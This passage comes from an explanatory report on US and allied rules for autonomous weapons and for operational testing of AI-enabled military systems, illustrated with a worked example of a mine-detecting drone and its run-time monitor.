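- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles, with the same restriction on targets;
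- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming a drone.

A missile-defence battery protecting a base, active protection on a crewed vehicle and many counter-drone systems can therefore avoid the senior review. The reason is that such defences have a narrow purpose and are useless if they fire too late. But they also leave operators the least time to correct an error. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement, but because operators have so little time, most of the assurance has to come from the tests.

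Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense and other reporters in 2023 that it sets requirements but does not ban any particular weapon.

A detector that only marks a mine is outside the directive because it doesn't apply force. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, as well as mines and unexploded ordnance themselves. A drone that photographs a minefield, or a sonar that reports a suspicious echo, therefore needs no review under it, even though a missed mine can kill. If engineers connected the detector to a weapon that fired automatically at each mine it found, the combined system could fall within the directive.

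### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public, so outsiders can still assess only the 2023 version.

The order prompted arguments about what the revision should contain. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would move some scrutiny from the missile or drone to the classifier, where the Patriot errors began. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s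 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update. As the deadline approached, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* argued for building human control into the systems instead of relying on definitions.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision to targeting doctrine, approved in April, in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official did not regard Patriot's older software as AI or counted switching the mode on as the human decision.

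In autumn 2026, the Pentagon issued a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse relevant test data from earlier approvals, and use interim approvals where testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. The memorandum does not change the rules for operating the systems. Vincent (2026) reported a corrected version on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

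Reusing test data is reasonable when the new site resembles the old one. But tests in an empty desert show little about how a system would behave beside a busy airport, even if the hardware and software are identical.

### Supervision and limits set in advance

Hawley doubts that human supervision achieves much when a system acts at machine speed. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that he says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users thought they had met it if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

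Better training would help, but Hawley doesn't think it would solve the problem. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then understanding an unusual situation within seconds. The more reliable the machine is, the less practice they get at correcting it. He calls the current position a "dangerous middle ground" because the automation still needs human help when people are poorly prepared to give it.

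People can exercise control before a threat appears. A commander can restrict a defence to certain areas, hours, speeds and types of target, and can turn it off when those restrictions no longer suit the situation. The Defense Science Board's safe corridors work this way. If batteries had been unable to fire into corridors that carried 90% of friendly flights, 4,100 of the 41,000 sorties in Iraq would have been exposed. At the same error rate per exposed sortie, the expected number of wrongful engagements would have fallen from two to 0.2, regardless of how tired the crew was or how much it trusted the system.

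Such limits also have drawbacks. An enemy who discovered a corridor could send missiles along it, and a damaged aircraft might have to leave it. Interference could also create a false track outside the corridor and send an interceptor towards a real aircraft nearby.

People also have to understand the limits they set. After the Tornado was shot down, the launchers were put on standby. This limit, set in advance, prevented any launch until the tactical director lifted it without realising what would follow. A clearer display could have warned him that "ready" meant "fire" in that mode. Testers can check crews' understanding by asking them during an exercise what the system would do if they gave a particular command or did nothing.

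Hawley accepts that highly automated operation is necessary against a large missile attack, when operators would be overwhelmed if they insisted on approving each shot. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. In Iraq, that could have meant using automatic mode only when a large missile attack was likely, and semi-automatic mode when nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

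## Official test rules and the decision to field a system

Two Department of Defense (DoD) documents set most of the American requirements for operational testing of AI-assisted detectors. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) governs operational tests of all military systems, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds requirements for systems that use AI or act autonomously. Both took effect on 9 December 2024 and bind the armed services.

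The Department of Defense issued two advisory guidebooks in 2025. The February guidebook covers AI-enabled systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in September, covers machines that act physically on their own and states that it "is not a directive". In June 2026, the White House ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The rewrite could change the requirements for armed systems, because the manual requires their test plans to satisfy the directive.

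Suppose the army wants a drone that flies itself along a road, photographs the ground and marks surface mines on a map for an engineer platoon. It carries no weapon, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply. Its developers trained the image-recognition model on labelled pictures, which the manual covers. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test methods for them mature. If the developers added a chatbot that described the route to the platoon, the army would still have to test the whole drone, but the manual's AI procedures wouldn't cover the chatbot.

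### Setting the requirement

The army decides what it needs the drone to do. Under the Department of Defense instruction, test planning starts alongside purchase planning, so that testers can object to requirements that can't be measured. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, sets up a test team. The manual requires this team to include AI experts and to help choose the measures of performance.

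Neither document sets a maximum error rate. The Department of Defense manual requires a test strategy to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but each programme sets its own values. The department's September guidebook argues that policy should specify outcomes and processes rather than fixed numbers, because new technology makes the numbers obsolete and because people start designing systems around a target. It cites Goodhart's law for the second reason.

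That is a reasonable position for rules that cover everything from small drones to missile defence. The 1997 specification for hand-held metal detectors could require a detection rate above 92% because it covered a single kind of product. But under the broader rules, the people who want a purchase to succeed have a say in how hard its test is. They could also choose a flattering measure, such as overall accuracy, which means little when mines are rare.

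A useful requirement might be for the drone to find at least 90% of surface mines on each of four kinds of ground, shown with 95% confidence, and to raise no more than one false alarm per kilometre of road. Demonstrating that detection rate would take at least 29 mines on each kind of ground, or 116 in all, with no misses. The army should set these numbers before it sees any results.

### Approving the test strategy

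The programme manager and test team next write a test strategy. Who approves it depends on whether the drone is on an oversight list kept by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. According to the Department of Defense instruction, DOT&E can list a programme because it is expensive, attracts interest from Congress or senior officials, or provides a critical capability. DOT&E must approve the strategy and operational test plans of every programme it lists for operational testing, and those tests cannot start until it does. A cheap drone might never be listed, in which case the army would normally give the approval.

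The Department of Defense manual requires the strategy to include a data card, which records where the pictures came from and how people labelled them, and a model card, which lists the model's abilities, limits and measured performance. The strategy must also explain how testers will evaluate soldiers and the drone together, and how the army will monitor the drone after fielding it.

The programme manager must make sure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. This access has to be written into the contract early. If the company could refuse on commercial grounds, testers could not check whether their test images resembled the ones the model was trained on.

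### Testing the data and the model

The manual divides the data into four sets.

| Data set | Who holds it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers, with access for testers | Teaching the model |
| Validation | Developers, with access for testers | Checking progress and adjusting settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measuring the finished model consistently |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judging how the model will perform in operations |

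The independent set must not share any items with the other sets. That rule alone would still allow near-identical frames from the same video to appear in different sets. The Department of Defense manual also requires the independent set to include examples unlike the training data, and suggests measuring how much the two sets differ. For the drone, that should mean including pictures from places not in the training data.

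The test agency must withhold the independent set from the developers. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" who helps to maintain the set. Since the programme manager has a stake in the result, the testers should choose the pictures themselves.

The manual warns that training on the same data twice can produce different models, so testers have to test the one the army will field. Developers may also have to compress the model to run it on the drone's small processor, and the manual tells evaluators to consider the effect of compression. If the full model found 92% of the mines and the compressed one found 85%, a laboratory test of the full model would overstate the share of mines the platoon's drone would find.

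Testers also have to look for failures between the conditions they planned to test. The performance of most physical equipment changes smoothly, so results at two ranges give a fair idea of performance halfway between them. The Department of Defense's February guidebook warns that this is often not true of machine-learning models. The drone might work at noon and at dusk but fail in mid-afternoon, when shadows fall at a particular angle.

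The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can estimate the average by running trials under a planned set of conditions. To find the worst case, they use the result of each trial to choose the next. If such a search produced 40 failures in 100 attempts, the drone's ordinary failure rate could still be far below 40%, because the testers were choosing conditions likely to make it fail. Combining the two sets of results would give a reliable measure of neither the average nor the worst case.

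### Developmental tests and simulation

Government developmental testers then test the drone's parts and the whole drone against the specifications. For the largest programmes under oversight, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering approves the plan for these tests. For a small drone, the army would normally make that decision.

The Department of Defense's September guidebook recommends mixing three kinds of test. In a constructive test, a computer models everything, including the drone, the road and the mines. In a virtual test, soldiers operate a simulated drone. In a live test, the real drone flies over inert mines. The guidebook advises using mostly constructive tests at first and adding the other two as the system matures.

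Simulation lets testers try thousands of combinations of weather, light and vegetation. Under the Department of Defense instruction, officials must accredit a simulation for its intended use before its results can count towards the operational evaluation, unless DOT&E waives the requirement. The February guidebook from the Department of Defense is more cautious about simulation than the September one. It says that simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions, and that those already validated for conventional systems will probably need validating again. For example, a simulation that works well for training pilots might draw grass with slightly the wrong texture, which could change what an image model detects. Testers could check this by photographing a real road, simulating the same road, and comparing which mines the model detects in each.

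Before a drone flies, testers also need to work out how it could become dangerous without any part breaking. In one method, system-theoretic process analysis, they list the losses to avoid, map who or what controls each action, and then consider what would happen if a command were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. The September guidebook describes a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023) in which experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through its required airworthiness and safety processes, the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. One issue was that the procedures for handing control between the human and the software were sometimes ambiguous.

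### Monitoring the detector while it works

The drone will eventually fly over ground where nobody has tested it. The Defense Department's February guidebook describes a safeguard called run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the model is dependable for each input. The monitor might check whether the picture is unlike any in the training data, or whether a tiny change to it would alter the model's output. If the model looks undependable, the system switches to a simpler but more reliable alternative, which for the drone could be soldiers searching that stretch of road by hand.

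Suppose a road network holds 1,000 surface mines, 800 on familiar kinds of ground and 200 on unfamiliar kinds. The detector misses 10% of the mines on familiar ground and 60% of those on unfamiliar ground, while a hand search misses 5% on both. Suppose also that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ground and that the mines are evenly spread.

| Arrangement | Mines missed (of 1,000) | Ground searched by hand |
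|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 200 | 0% |
| Monitor recognises 20% of unfamiliar ground | 176 | 8% |
| Monitor recognises 80% of unfamiliar ground | 110 | 20% |
| Search everything by hand | 50 | 100% |

A good monitor nearly halves the misses and requires a fifth of the manual work. A poor one helps very little, and soldiers may be too quick to trust the ground it doesn't flag. The guidebook therefore tells testers to verify that the monitor recognises unreliable results in real time, that the system switches promptly to the alternative, and that the alternative works when needed. If people provide the alternative, testers also have to consider their fatigue and response time. Even with these measures, 110 missed mines would not be acceptable, and the army would still have to decide whether soldiers could use the map to choose a safe route or only to find the most dangerous stretches.

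### Operational tests with troops

The army's operational test agency runs the next stage. The Department of Defense instruction requires a system representative of the one troops will receive, trained operators, and realistic conditions, including relevant extremes of weather and terrain. If the testers lose required data, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement. For a listed programme, DOT&E must also agree to changes in the plan.

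The Department of Defense manual also requires testers to find out how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether they can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also assess "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This is a weak standard, because a platoon can be confident in a detector that works poorly.

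The February guidebook from the Department of Defense advises testers to measure soldiers' trust across operating conditions and compare it with the system's performance. For example, a drone might find 95% of surface mines on gravel but only 40% in tall grass. If platoons hand-search ground the drone hasn't marked equally often in both places, their reliance hasn't adjusted to its performance, however highly they rate it in a questionnaire. The guidebook also advises evaluating the training with representative soldiers instead of engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews.

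### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case organises the army's laboratory scores, simulations, flight tests and observations of soldiers into an argument that the system is fit for a stated purpose. It starts with one main claim, divides that claim into smaller ones, and links each to evidence. The Department of Defense guidebook also advises recording "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

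The main claim for the drone could be that an engineer platoon may use it to look for surface mines on gravel roads in daylight. The figures below are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone finds at least 90% of surface mines on gravel by day | It found 59 of 60 replicas in blind trials at six sites | Real mines may be dirtier than the replicas |
| The monitor flags unfamiliar ground | It flagged all 45 unfamiliar stretches | The testers may have chosen obvious ones |
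| Soldiers search flagged ground by hand | Platoons searched 28 of 30 flagged stretches | Crews under fire may skip the search |
| Updates do not make the drone worse | Each new version passes the same tests as the last | A new type of mine may be missing from those tests |

The argument connecting these claims is that every surface mine lies either on ground the drone handles well or on ground that soldiers will search themselves. It is weakest on whether soldiers will do the searching. The first result supports a detection rate of at least 92%, at 95% confidence, if the trials are independent, but the third result shows only that platoons search at least about 80% of flagged stretches. More flights over replicas would do little to help, because they don't test the soldiers' behaviour.

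An assurance case can also seem stronger than it is. If the four claims were independent and a decision-maker thought each was 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four were true would be only 81%. According to the guidebook, overall confidence is difficult to judge. A sensible check is to have someone outside the programme write the defeaters, since the people who built the drone are less likely to think of them.

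### The report and the decision

The test agency reports to the head of its service and the programme manager. For a listed programme, DOT&E analyses the data separately and sends a report to the defence secretary, the defence committees in Congress and the official who makes the purchasing decision. These reports cover effectiveness (whether troops can accomplish the mission with the system) and suitability, which includes reliability and maintenance.

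The milestone decision authority, the official who decides on production and fielding, must consider the reports but isn't bound by their conclusions. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until DOT&E has submitted its report on the initial operational test, though even a critical report meets this requirement.

The army can approve a system in stages. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends task-based certification, which works like the step-by-step qualification of a human operator. The army could approve the drone for gravel roads in daylight, then add grass or night flying after further tests. Troops would get a useful tool sooner, without the army claiming that it works everywhere. But commanders would have to enforce the limits, because a platoon in a hurry might use the drone at night anyway.

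### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

The Department of Defense manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for when further testing is necessary. Test organisations must support timely detection of data drift (a gradual change in what the sensors record) and the means to return to an earlier software version if problems appear. The department's guidebook advises setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention.

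Monitoring software cannot count missed mines, so a unit would have to keep laying replica mines to apply such a threshold to misses. Suppose it lays 20 each month and requests a retest if the drone misses three or more. If the drone's true detection rate fell from 95% to 80%, the unit would have a 79% chance of requesting a retest in the first month. If the rate stayed at 95%, the unit would request an unnecessary retest in about 7.5% of months.

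The manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers will retrain the models, and which regression tests will follow. For systems that keep learning in use, the February guidebook says regression tests should cover worst-case as well as average performance.

Repeating every test after every change would make rapid updates impossible. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests isolating critical software from the rest, so that changes to the less important parts need only limited testing. New battery-management software, for example, might leave the image model untouched. A change to the map display is harder to classify. Even if the display code is isolated and the model detects the same objects, a fainter symbol for a suspected mine could affect what soldiers notice.

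### When the need is urgent

The United States has a faster route for urgent equipment that it can field in less than two years. The Department of Defense instruction still requires testing, but only as much as officials need to make the production and deployment decisions. The test strategy must include a plan for assessing the equipment after deployment, along with user feedback and plans for correcting faults. Some evidence that would normally come before fielding therefore comes when soldiers are already relying on the system.

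Another route, middle-tier acquisition, speeds up prototyping and fielding. The instruction requires programmes to have a test strategy and relevant test plans before they formally enter this route. If the system is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E must approve these documents by the end of the planning phase.

Whether to field the drone early depends on what soldiers would do without it. Suppose units come across 200 surface mines a month and miss 40 with their present search. They would miss 20 with a drone that works on the local ground, but 100 if it worked badly there and they relied on it anyway. Immediate fielding would reduce the expected number of misses only if the drone had more than a 75% chance of working. A few days of flying over replicas on local roads could remove much of the uncertainty, which would be worth the delay even in an emergency.

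Early fielding is also less risky if soldiers keep using their old search method alongside the drone. The drone can then find mines the old search misses, though it saves no time. Commanders could let the drone replace the old search once the post-deployment assessment has shown how many mines the drone misses.

### Speed and the independence of testers

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued in his memorandum that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed fielding. He expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

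The instruction partly supports the complaint about duplication. It requires the service's test agency and DOT&E to analyse the available test data separately, and DOT&E also reviews strategies, plans and changes during tests. Each approval can add delay, and troops waiting for a detector have to use something worse.

But a second analysis can catch serious errors, as it did when the navy overstated the reliability of its unmanned mine-hunting craft. A smaller office has less time to go through raw data this way. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately.

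DOT&E has continued to criticise the services, and in March 2026 it still found too little data to judge the navy's mine-hunting package. But noticing missing tests is easier than uncovering the reliability error, which took detailed work. The cut has probably weakened independent testing. DOT&E could avoid this by overseeing fewer programmes, but then more systems would depend on the judgement of the service that wants them.

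The staff reduction could also affect the rules for AI. DOT&E issued the manual, which is due for an update once methods exist for testing generative AI and reinforcement learning. The office now has fewer people to judge when those methods are good enough.

### British and allied rules

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Part 1 is a directive that British defence organisations must follow. It covers AI throughout defence, from planning to disposal, and requires each organisation to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it applies the ministry's ethical principles. Like the American manual, it leaves error limits to individual projects.

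The main difference is that JSP 936 leaves the checking to senior officers inside the defence organisations and to existing safety and assurance processes. It does not create an equivalent of DOT&E, which must report separately to the legislature. Naming an officer makes it clear who is responsible if the British mine-detecting drones go into service too early. But that officer works for the organisation that wants the drones, so independent testing is more important.

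NATO's 2021 AI strategy is much more general. Its principle of reliability calls for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and allies may rely on their own national certification. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy similarly calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing" but doesn't define either word with a number. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration by September 2025, including Britain, France, Japan and Australia, but not Russia, China or India.

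Two allies clearing a road together could follow the same principles and approve the same drone on different evidence. One might approve it after it found 29 of 29 replicas on local ground, and the other after a demonstration with no recorded misses or false alarms. An allied commander would need to see the test results, including the kinds of mine and ground, before relying on either approval.
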